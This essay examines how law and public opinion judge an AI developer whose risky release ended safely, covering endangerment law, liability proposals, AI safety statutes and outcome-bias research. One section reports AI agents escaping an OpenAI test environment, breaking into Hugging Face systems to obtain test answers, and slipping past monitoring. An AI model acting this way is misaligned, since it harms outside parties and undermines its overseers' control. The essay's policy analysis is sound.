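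The Model Penal Code also has a special rule for guns. A federal regulation that copies it, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Recklessly endangering another person*, presumes both recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, whether or not they believed it was loaded. This addresses the excuse "I thought it was empty", but does not settle what happens if the gun really was empty. Vermont's version covers that case, since its presumption applies "whether or not the firearm actually was loaded", according to WomensLaw's *Recklessly endangering another person*. One reason for such a rule is that people who point guns at others rarely have good grounds for being sure that doing so is safe. The same could be said of A, but no such presumption applies to software.

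In the English Science Museum case of 1993, inspectors had found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers at one of the museum's buildings. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum argued that the prosecution had not proved any actual risk to the public. According to XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger*, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in the 1974 Act means a possibility of danger, and that a narrower reading would remove much of the Act's force.

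This is more helpful to a prosecutor than *Davis*, but the museum's towers really did contain dangerous bacteria, so the court did not have to decide whether a museum would expose anyone to a risk if its towers were clean but it had good reason to think they were contaminated. Later cases also limit the idea. CMS's *R v Chargot* explains that the House of Lords confined the Act to material risks that a reasonable person would appreciate and guard against. In *R v Porter* (2008), a three-year-old jumped from some steps in a school playground, hurt his head and later died in hospital. The Court of Appeal quashed the headmaster's conviction because, as Estates Gazette reports, the prosecution had to prove a real risk and not a "fanciful or hypothetical" one. A's release might well count as creating a risk if these tests depend on what a reasonable person would have guarded against beforehand,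 but if they require a danger that really existed, A could still argue that there was none.

### Why attempts are treated differently

If the man in *Davis* had meant to kill the officers, his jammed gun would not have been a defence to attempted murder. Simons explains that impossibility is no defence to an attempt, because an attempt depends on what the person intended. Under the Model Penal Code, too, liability depends on the circumstances as the person believed them to be, according to the American Law Institute's explanatory notes.

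Judging A by its beliefs would help its critics' case, because A believed there was a 10% chance of catastrophe. But the law of attempts generally covers only people who want the harm to happen or believe that it will, and A hoped and expected that it would not. A may therefore escape a charge of attempt. It may also escape a charge of endangerment, because if its system was harmless, it may not have created the danger that the charge requires.

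Colorado, unlike most American states, recognises the offence of "attempted reckless manslaughter", which was the charge in the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Griego* (2018). This offence might not close the gap, because it requires the defendant to have placed another person at risk of death, and A could again reply that it had not.

### How much still depends on the result

Even where endangerment is a crime, the penalty is usually much lower than if someone had died. Under the Model Penal Code, reckless endangerment carries at most a year in prison. If the same conduct kills someone, it is manslaughter, with a maximum of ten years, or murder, with a maximum of life, if the conduct also showed extreme indifference to human life. If courts applied these rules to A and B and accepted that A had endangered people, A's executives might face a year in prison and B's might face life.

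Hall's case shows how firmly the law can separate endangerment from killing. If he had narrowly missed the other skier, he could not have been convicted of any kind of homicide. He was sentenced to 90 days in jail and three years' probation. On appeal, he argued that the jury should have been allowed to consider the lesser charge of reckless endangerment, but the Los Angeles Times reports that the court rejected the argument because he had admitted that his conduct caused a death.

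The Code punishes attempts more severely than endangerment. It punishes an attempt as severely as the completed crime, except for the most serious crimes, so attempted murder still ranks below murder.

Civil law depends even more on results. To recover damages for negligence, a claimant must have suffered some harm, so a driver who speeds past a pedestrian and narrowly misses her normally owes her nothing. In 2007 the House of Lords rejected claims by workers whose employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. The workers had harmless scarring around their lungs, a risk of developing a fatal disease and worry about that risk, but the judges held that none of these counted as damage. Courts can sometimes order people to stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone, but such an order is no use once the danger has passed.

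The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why a criminal should be punished less just because the harm he intended happened not to occur, when he may be as wicked and as dangerous as one who succeeds. He also rejected the idea that punishing failure adds nothing to deterrence, because some people who are unsure of succeeding would take the chance only if failure went unpunished.

### Lewis's penal lottery

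The philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), tried to find a better defence of the practice. In his example, Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, equally determined to kill. Dee hits and is executed for murder, while Dum misses and serves a short prison sentence. Lewis can see no difference in what they deserve, how dangerous they are, or how much we want to deter people like them.

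Lewis rejects several explanations for punishing failed attempts less. One is that a lighter sentence for failure discourages the criminal from trying again, but punishing two attempts more than one would also do this. Another is that successful attempts tend to be more wholehearted. Lewis agrees that they are on average, but thinks success is far too unreliable as evidence of wholeheartedness. Even if older criminals were more wholehearted than younger ones, it would be unjust to sentence people by age.

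Lewis's own suggestion is that we already punish Dee and Dum equally, by making each of them face the same risk. He argues for this by starting with an openly random punishment and changing it one step at a time:

1. A court sentences everyone who tries to kill to the same risk of death that he imposed on his victim. If the victim had an 80% chance of dying, the criminal draws from eight short straws and two long ones, and a short straw means execution.
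2. An official draws the straws before the trial and keeps the result secret unless the court convicts.
3. The official announces the result immediately. People may now know during the trial that the defendant will escape execution, but this does not change what he deserves.
4. Winners serve a short prison sentence, so that people still take their trials seriously.
5. The official replaces the straws with an exact re-enactment of the crime. If the stand-in victim dies, the criminal loses.
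6. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. If the real victim died, the criminal is executed, and if not, he serves the short sentence.

The last step is our present practice. Lewis thinks none of the changes makes a significant difference to justice, so if the lottery with straws is just, our practice is too. The argument works with any severe punishment, not only the death penalty.

The final version is also more practical, because the court does not have to measure the risk. With straws, the court would have to decide whether "risk" meant the objective chance, the criminal's own estimate, or what someone with more or less information could reasonably have believed. When the crime itself serves as the lottery, the criminal's risk matches the victim's in all of these senses. For A and B, the court therefore does not have to choose between the 10% risk on A's evidence and the objective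 chance, which may have been zero. It also does not matter that training had settled the result before A released its system, because Lewis requires only that criminals cannot know the outcome before they decide whether to act.

The obvious objection is that Dee is dead and Dum is not, which does not look like equal treatment. Lewis replies that we often use lotteries to share burdens we cannot divide, and consider this fair. The criminals also chose to commit crimes for which they knew they would face the lottery. Pomona College's *Punishment lottery*, a set of course notes, records a student's answer that equal risks do not make the punishments equal, because the loser suffers something extra. In reply, the notes compare the criminals to people who buy lottery tickets and have no complaint when they lose.

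Lewis was not convinced by his own defence. He thought the argument for the lottery was the stronger one, but he still concluded, without being able to explain why, that our practice is probably unjust.

The defence would not excuse A even if it succeeded. In Lewis's lottery the winners are still guilty, and in the version that matches our practice they still go to prison for a while. If the law acquits A, A has not won this lottery, because no court has sentenced it to take part. The lottery also works only if someone survives to punish the losers. If B's catastrophe kills everyone, its executives die with their victims, but they would have died even if they had done nothing wrong.

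## Could an AI developer be held liable for a gamble that ended well?

A prosecutor who charged Developer A with reckless endangerment would have no victims to show the jury. She would still have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that A knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In some states, she would also have to prove that the danger was real.

### The charge against A, element by element

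Awareness would be the easiest part to prove. A's evaluators recorded a 10% estimate, and if emails show that the executives read it, they can hardly claim ignorance. Their public remarks about the dangers of AI would be weaker evidence, because someone can fear AI in general without thinking this particular system is dangerous.

Earlier warnings can also prove awareness. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* describes *People v. Knoller*, a California case about a woman whose dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their building. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, and people had told her to muzzle the dogs. A jury convicted her of murder. The state's supreme court later held that for this kind of murder, the defendant must be aware of endangering someone's life but need not be aware that death is highly probable. A's executives were aware that they were endangering lives.

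Prosecutors have had less success against manufacturers, even when people have died. After three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto, Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide, arguing that its executives had ignored a known flaw to save money. The jury acquitted Ford. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the distracted backup driver instead.

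Jurors would probably have to decide whether the risk was substantial from conflicting expert testimony. Suppose A's experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, the prosecutor's put it at 20%, and a juror thinks each side is equally likely to be right. Her estimate should be about 10% (0.5 × 0.0001 + 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.1), which is substantial when so many lives are at stake. But A's lawyers would argue that a 50% chance that the risk was only 0.01% is a reasonable doubt.

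The lawyers' argument is strong if the prosecutor must prove an objective danger. If evidential probability is enough, the 10% already reflects the experts' disagreement. The evidential reading seems better, since the objective one would make developers safest from prosecution in the fields people understand least.

A could offer several justifications, such as the diseases its system might cure or the more dangerous rival it was trying to beat. In court, its best argument might be that it ran the same tests as other developers. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that courts treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence, though following them is not a complete defence.

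Courts also tend to examine how someone carried out an activity rather than whether they should have done it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court will consider whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car. A judge who approached A's case this way might check that A had run the usual tests and never consider whether a 10% risk was worth taking. But a jury deciding whether A was reckless would have to consider that, and the prosecutor could point to C's precautions as a safer option that A had turned down.

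Even then, A could argue that an aligned system endangered nobody. That argument would probably defeat the charge in New York but might not in North Dakota.

American courts might also hesitate because no AI system has caused a catastrophe of this kind, and courts are more comfortable stopping people from repeating conduct that has already killed someone. If fleeing from the police in a car recklessly endangers a passenger, so does fleeing in a van or a boat, but it is less obvious what releasing an AI system resembles. A prosecutor could reasonably compare it to building a bridge with poor materials or failing to restrain a dangerous dog, but bridges and dogs have killed people before. A judge would probably want evidence that AI systems had already done something like what the prosecutor feared.

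### California's suit against OpenAI

Some evidence of that sort appeared in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from an OpenAI test environment. The agents ran on experimental models and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for about two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no wider effect on what its customers use.

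On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has yet tested these allegations.

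The suit relies on two general laws that were not written for AI. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He is also seeking restitution, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, the penalties would total $400,000. The state may argue for a much higher count, but the orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

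*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that the company takes misalignment seriously and would keep working with Attorney General Bonta's office on industry-wide safety standards.

OpenAI has a point that other labs have had similar incidents. Slabe (2026) notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Anthropic found three earlier intrusions when it reviewed its own tests, and that Meta made a similar disclosure. These incidents would help OpenAI if they showed that nobody yet knew how to contain such agents, but they would not excuse OpenAI for neglecting precautions it could have taken.

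The case has barely begun. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported on 23 November that Bonta had defended the lawsuit in his weekly newsletter. The article mentioned no ruling.

OpenAI's position differs slightly from A's because its agents broke into another company's systems. But the damage was small, and much of Bonta's case concerns what might happen next. Barmann reports that the state fears rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe, which is almost exactly the charge against A. However, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, he also accuses the company of harming Floridians, and nobody could accuse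 A of harming anyone.

### Suing to stop the danger

Nobody can win damages from A, because nobody has been harmed. A suit to stop the danger avoids this problem if a court hears it while the outcome is still unknown. On the day of release, A and B have the same evidence, so a judge would have no grounds for stopping one and not the other. A could not defend itself by pointing to the good outcome, since nobody would know about it yet. The judge could also order something milder than a ban, such as delaying public release until A had taken C's precautions.

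The main weakness of such a suit is timing. Bonta sued four months after the attack, which is quick for a lawsuit but slow compared with how fast developers release models. If A's system proved safe in the meantime, a court would have little left to stop, although it might still make orders about A's next release. The state would also have to learn of the 10% estimate in time. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, redacted messages and already public information.

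A claim for deception could succeed even after the danger had passed. If A told customers that its system was safe despite estimating the risk at 10% in its own report, it misled them however the system later behaved. The penalties Bonta is seeking depend on the number of violations, not the amount of damage, so A might have to pay them despite its luck. But the claim would punish A only for hiding the gamble, so A could have avoided it by publishing the 10% figure and then releasing the system anyway.

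### Why damages cannot deter the largest gambles

The threat of damages makes a company more careful only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose A is worth $500 billion and courts award $10 million for each death. Damages for 50,000 deaths would take everything A has, so it would lose no more by killing a million people. A 10% chance of killing a million people is an expected harm of $1 trillion, but A's expected loss is only $50 billion. If releasing early would earn A $60 billion, it would profit on average from the gamble.

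In practice, the threat of liability may be weaker still. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider enormous awards unfair. They add that the threat depends on each company's own estimate of the risk, so it least restrains the developers that most underestimate the danger.

Insurance could raise the limit somewhat, but no plausible policy would cover a million deaths. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable". Extinction is the clearest example, but they also include disasters that would leave the courts unable to function.

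### Would the new proposals reach A?

Weil wants courts to treat the development of advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law applies strict liability to these "abnormally dangerous" activities, so anyone who carries them out must pay for the resulting harm even if they were careful. Porcaro (2026) takes a similar view in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. Van der Merwe and colleagues think advanced AI could conceivably qualify but warn that courts are reluctant to add activities to this category.

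Strict liability alone would not solve the problem of harms too large to pay for, so Weil adds punitive damages for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Nobody intended the system to behave like this, and a more cunning one might have waited to do something far worse. Weil would make the company pay for that larger risk as well as for the injuries.

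How well punitive damages work depends on how often small disasters precede large ones. If there are 1,000 such warnings for every catastrophe, the damages in each case need to cover only a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost, so they could address harms 1,000 times larger than the most a company could insure against. With ten warnings per catastrophe, they could address harms only ten times larger, which is far too little for extinction. Weil concedes that if warnings are rare, governments may need to require approval before AI systems are released, as they do for new drugs.

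Companies might also learn to prevent the embarrassing small failures without making the catastrophe less likely. In an online comment, Weil agrees this is a danger. He would allow punitive damages only where the cheapest way to reduce the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk.

The Hugging Face attack looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind, and Slabe notes that OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". But Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, and a court cannot award punitive damages without a plaintiff. Slabe considers the partnership a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

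A fully aligned system would give no such warning, so A would pay no punitive damages. Weil's insurance proposal might still affect A. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which Weil was to propose requiring developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. If the law required $20 billion of coverage and an insurer accepted A's 10% estimate, a fair premium would be about $2 billion, and A would have to pay it before anyone knew how the gamble would end. However, van der Merwe and colleagues say insurers may be unable to cover such uncertain and unprecedented risks.

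The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that the campaign group published in July 2026, would also make developers strictly liable, but only for catastrophes. These include 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, $1 billion of property damage within a year, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not defend itself by saying that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. A state's attorney general could seek court orders as well as penalties, but she would be enforcing a rule that makes developers liable for catastrophic harm, so it is unclear what she could do about A.

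Slabe proposes a new crime, modelled on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that a company's AI system caused harm above a set threshold. The company would then be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. The offence would cover systems a company uses internally as well as those it releases.

Slabe wants a new offence because no existing one squarely fits what happened to Hugging Face. A human hacker would have committed several crimes, but an AI system is not a legal person, and no employee intended the attack. This gap matters less for A, because people at A knowingly decided to release the system.

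| | A: gambled, safe | B: gambled, catastrophe | C: careful, safe | D: careful, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for negligence | Not liable | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Weil's strict liability and punitive damages | Liable only if a smaller harm occurs | Liable | Liable only if a smaller harm occurs | Liable |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Not liable | Liable | Not liable | Liable |
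| Slabe's offence | Not guilty | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty if it proves its precautions were reasonable |

The entries for B and D assume that the courts are still working. Of the three proposals, only Slabe's offence distinguishes B from D. Slabe chose it partly for that reason, arguing that convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation a conviction should express. None of the proposals makes A liable for the gamble itself.

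Slabe mentions a US law that makes it a crime to wilfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, a failure that was central to TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. A similar offence for AI developers could punish A for releasing its system without adequate safeguards, even if the system never hurt anyone.

### Safety laws that do not wait for harm

Some AI safety laws already work roughly like this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, they must also publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments before releasing a model. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company that fails to publish the required documents, report an incident or follow its own framework faces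 a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general does not have to show that anyone was hurt.

If A's framework ruled out any release with more than a 1% risk of catastrophe, A broke the law by releasing its system at a 10% risk. If the framework set no limit, A may have complied with it while taking the same gamble. This gives developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks. The penalty is also small. SB 53's strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

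The duty to report incidents has gaps too. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to examine general-purpose models, make developers reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The fines are for breaching the Act's obligations, so the Commission could act against A even though its system had done no harm. It may prefer not to, since it describes technical talks with developers as its "first tool of choice".

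Two other American laws take effect in January 2027. New York originally planned penalties under its RAISE Act of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois passed its law in July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the main duties begin only in 2028.

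### The case against punishing harmless risks

Making developers liable for every risk could stop them from releasing useful systems. Weil replies that if the benefits of a system exceed its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for both. But this assumes that the developer can charge for most of the good it does. Suppose a system is worth 100 to society, causes an expected harm of 30, and earns its developer 20. Society would gain 70, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would expect to lose 10 and would not release the system. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise this problem and think it is worse under strict liability than under negligence.

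Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could also leave the people it protects worse off, if it raises their insurance costs by more than the extra safety is worth to them.

These objections give little reason not to stop A, whose gamble was a bad bet for society unless the benefits of an early release were enormous. They matter much more for a developer that takes a one-in-a-million risk to release a system that helps doctors.

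Vague rules are another problem. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). More specific rules might not help much. Weil thinks no set of rules could guarantee safety, short of a global ban on models above some level of capability. If so, a company that follows every rule could still be gambling. Some violations might also not endanger anyone.

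Regulators may also judge too harshly in hindsight. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", but that is much easier to say after the attack. If officials reviewed A's records after B's catastrophe, every doubt that A's staff had written down could look like a warning that A had ignored. That would give companies another reason not to write down their doubts. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, or treat good records as evidence that a company was not negligent.

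A clear limit that applies before release would reduce both problems. If the law forbade releasing any system to which outside evaluators gave more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, A would have known it was breaking the law, and officials would not have to work out afterwards what A should have foreseen. The limit would stop many harmless systems, but laws against drunk driving also stop many people who would have got home safely.

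## How do people judge risky decisions that turn out well?

When a law punishes harm rather than risk, the people who apply it already know how the decision turned out. So do voters, journalists and investors. Psychologists have tested since at least the 1970s whether knowing the result changes how people judge a decision, and they have found that it usually does, even among people who say it shouldn't.

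### The same decision with two endings

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him working. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. On average, he can expect to live longer with the operation (0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years) than without it (10 more years). The students rated the doctor's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

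The students saw both versions, separated by other cases, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Even so, across all pairs they rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time and the failed one higher 9% of the time. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias, which means letting a result affect how we judge a decision when the result reveals nothing more about what the decision-maker knew. When they asked eight of the students whether results should count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

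Perhaps the students suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't, in which case a death might suggest a careless choice. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man could choose either a certain $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and 40 people rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated the gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, although a loss was no evidence that his chance of winning had been below 80%. What he had missed also affected their ratings of the cautious choice, which were 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

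In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case in a preregistered online study of 692 people. Each person saw only one ending. On average, people rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. The gap between these averages, divided by the standard deviation, gives an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.10. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When the patient made the decision himself, d was 0.77.

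Nearly all the students Baron and Hershey asked thought a decision's result should not count in judging it, but most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants thought it should, and only 44 thought it should not. This makes the findings harder to interpret. Some of the majority may have thought the question was about possible results, which any sensible patient considers. But if many people really think a good result makes a decision better, they aren't making a mistake by their own standards when they judge it that way. The 44 who disagreed were still influenced by the result (d = 0.64), so at least they were making a mistake by their own standards.

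### Wrongness, blame and punishment

People can think a decision was poor without blaming anyone for it. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) tested whether outcomes affect some moral judgments more than others. In one story, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether she thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether it does. He asked some people how wrong her behaviour was and others how much blame she deserved.

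| Share of the variation in ratings explained by | How wrong was it? | How much blame? |
|---|---|---|
| What the person believed | 62% | 50% |
| What the person wanted | 21% | 13% |
| What happened | 3% | 22% |

Outcomes affected judgments of blame much more than judgments of wrongness, though the person's beliefs mattered most for both. Punishment also depended on whether the person had caused harm. This may explain why people can say that two drunk drivers behaved equally badly and still want a much longer sentence for the one who hit a child.

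*Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), a review of this research, likewise reports that people judge wrongness mainly by what someone believed and wanted. It adds that people may reason backwards, from what happened to what the person must have been thinking. If so, the outcome could affect blame indirectly, by changing what people think about the decision.

### Seeing one outcome or both

In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery examined whether people still treat lucky and unlucky agents differently when they can compare the two, using a version of Nagel's bath example. Anna is bathing her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand near the tub and leaves for five minutes, believing he will wait. When she returns, he has drowned. Beth does the same, but her son is still standing where she left him.

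In one study, 196 people each read about only one of the mothers. Anna's readers judged her more harshly than Beth's readers judged Beth, with a small to medium effect on blame (d = 0.39) and a large one on punishment (d = 0.79). Of another 95 people who read both stories, 87% thought Anna and Beth were equally blameworthy and 89% thought they had acted equally wrongly, but only 64% would punish them equally.

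Kneer and Machery found much the same when they asked about a toymaker who buys paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead, and doesn't test the paint. In one version, three children die. Among 320 people who read both versions, 83% blamed the two toymakers equally and 55% would punish them equally.

Hindsight bias, the tendency to think something was more likely once we know that it happened, seems to explain why people who see only one story judge the unlucky person more harshly. Kneer and Machery asked 566 people further questions about the bath, with each person reading about either Anna or Beth. People did not think Anna knew more about the danger than Beth did. But they put the chance of an accident at 59% for Anna and 47% for Beth, and were more inclined to say that Anna should have realised an accident was likely, meaning that she had been more negligent.

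In the toymaker study, Kneer and Machery detected no effect of the deaths on blame beyond what perceived risk and negligence explained. But participants wanted to punish the unlucky toymaker more, even when the analysis allowed for negligence. Similarly, Nobes et al. (2023) found that participants judging people who cause accidents usually chose severe punishments only if the person seemed negligent and the result was bad.

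Kneer and Machery's results conflict with Cushman's on blame. In their studies, people judged blame much as they judged wrongness, whereas in Cushman's, judgments of blame were closer to judgments of punishment. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Cushman asked how much "blame" someone deserved, while Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" the person was, and some unpublished studies suggest that outcomes affect answers to the second question less. Perhaps "blame" makes people think of being angry with someone, while "blameworthy" makes them consider whether the anger is fair.

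### Can people correct for hindsight?

Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* reports ten experiments with 2,043 people. The main story is closer to a company's decision. Ms Russel owns a strawberry farm and houses her workers near a river that flooded two years ago. This year she concludes there will be no flood and spends the money for flood barriers on refurbishing the workers' kitchens. In one version nothing happens, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children.

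Kneer and Skoczeń tested several ways to make people's judgments depend less on the outcome. Some participants estimated the risk before they learned what happened. Others read two possible outcomes and then learned which one had occurred. A third group read that an expert witness had put the chance of a flood at 5%.

| What participants saw | Effect of the result on blame (d) | Effect on punishment (d) |
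|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Both endings, for two different farmers | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| One ending, after estimating the risk | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Two possible endings, one of them real | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| One ending, with the expert's 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Estimating the risk first helped least. When Kneer and Skoczeń combined these results with those from a second story, about a driver who speeds through a junction, they could not confirm that estimating the risk reduced the outcome's effect on blame. Imagining the other ending and hearing from the expert both worked better. People who heard the expert's figure judged Ms Russel equally negligent whether or not the flood came, though they still blamed her somewhat more if it did.

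The expert's figure only partly replaced people's own impressions. More than half of the participants still put the objective chance of a flood above 5% after being told it was 5%. Kneer and Skoczeń think courts should make more use of experts in this way, but they warn that an expert with so much influence needs to be right. Relying on an expert's estimate would be a serious problem in a case about AI, where experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

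### Near misses

The experiments so far are about judging other people, but a lucky escape can also affect what people do next. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* that organisations learn from obvious failures but find it harder to learn from near misses, in which chance helped to prevent a failure. Managers count these events as successes and feel safer afterwards.

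Dillon and Tinsley found that people gave about the same ratings to a manager whose project had escaped failure by luck as to one whose project had simply succeeded. In another of their experiments, people who were told about earlier near misses took more risk than people who weren't.

A good result can reasonably make people feel only a little safer, because one safe release is weak evidence. If A's staff had thought a 1% risk and a 10% risk equally likely, a safe release should lower their overall estimate only from 5.5% to about 5.3%, which would hardly justify dropping a single test. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish calculated risk from the risk people feel, and the danger is that the felt risk will fall much further than the calculated one.

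*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) defines near misses as events with "some nontrivial expectation of ending in disaster" that avoid it by chance. As the title indicates, a near miss can make people more or less willing to take risks. This presumably depends partly on whether the event looks like a narrow escape. The attack on Hugging Face was visible, so people could be alarmed by it. A's release also fits the definition, because the chance of disaster was 10% on A's own evidence, but its staff would see only a system that worked.

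### What would people make of Developer A?

These experiments used short stories about baths, toys and floods. None involved an AI developer, so applying the results to A is an extrapolation. Most participants were Americans recruited online, and they judged an imaginary person who had endangered a few people at most. They had no financial stake in the case and no existing opinion of the person.

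With that caution, what matters most about A is that people will usually see it alone. Philosophers compare A with B, but the public may never see a B, just as people who see a driver get home safely don't usually see another who drove the same way and hit a child. So people would probably underestimate the risk, judge A less careless than they would have judged B, and have little desire to punish A.

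They might not excuse A, though. In Kneer and Machery's study of 566 people, those who read only about Beth still thought she had behaved badly, even though her son was fine. They rated her wrongness at 5.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.0 for Anna. The good outcome made a bigger difference to the punishment ratings, which were 3.2 for Beth and 4.6 for Anna.

Two differences between Beth and A should make people harsher on A. Beth believed her son would stay where he was, while A knew there was a 10% chance of catastrophe, and in Cushman's experiments what the person believed mattered most. A also endangered far more people. But every participant who read about Beth learned exactly what she had done. If A keeps its estimate secret, the public may not realise that A gambled.

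Publishing the estimate might have the same effect as the expert's testimony about the flood. But A's supporters could cite their own experts who had always put the risk near zero, and the safe result would seem to prove them right. A journalist might do better to describe in detail what would have happened if the system had been misaligned, because imagining the other outcome also reduced the effect of the actual one.

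A's success could also damage the reputation of C, the careful developer. People thought less of the man who took the certain $200 when they learned that he would have won the gamble. If A releases early and nothing goes wrong, C's months of testing may look timid, even though C's decision was just as sensible as before. Investors who reason like this would reward A when they should reward C.

A catastrophe at B could hurt or help A's reputation. It would let people compare the two developers, and most of Kneer and Machery's participants blamed both agents equally when they could compare them. But Cushman found that people blame a failed attempt less if the intended harm then happens for an unrelated reason than if it never happens. This may not apply to A, which did not intend any harm, but the public might be so angry with B that it forgot about A.

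It is also unclear whether a good result makes people too lenient or a bad one makes them too harsh. Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither they nor Baron and Hershey included a group who heard no result. Their experiments therefore show a gap between how people judge success and failure, but not how much of it would come from leniency toward A and how much from harshness toward B.

### Do the experiments show who deserves blame?

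Kneer and Machery think their results largely dissolve the problem of moral luck. The problem arises only if people believe that an unlucky agent is more to blame than a lucky one who acted the same way, and hardly anyone seems to believe this after comparing the two. On their view, people who see only the unlucky case judge it more harshly because hindsight misleads them. Many people do punish unlucky agents more even after comparing them, but punishment has other purposes, such as deterrence, so they may not think the unlucky agent is a worse offender.

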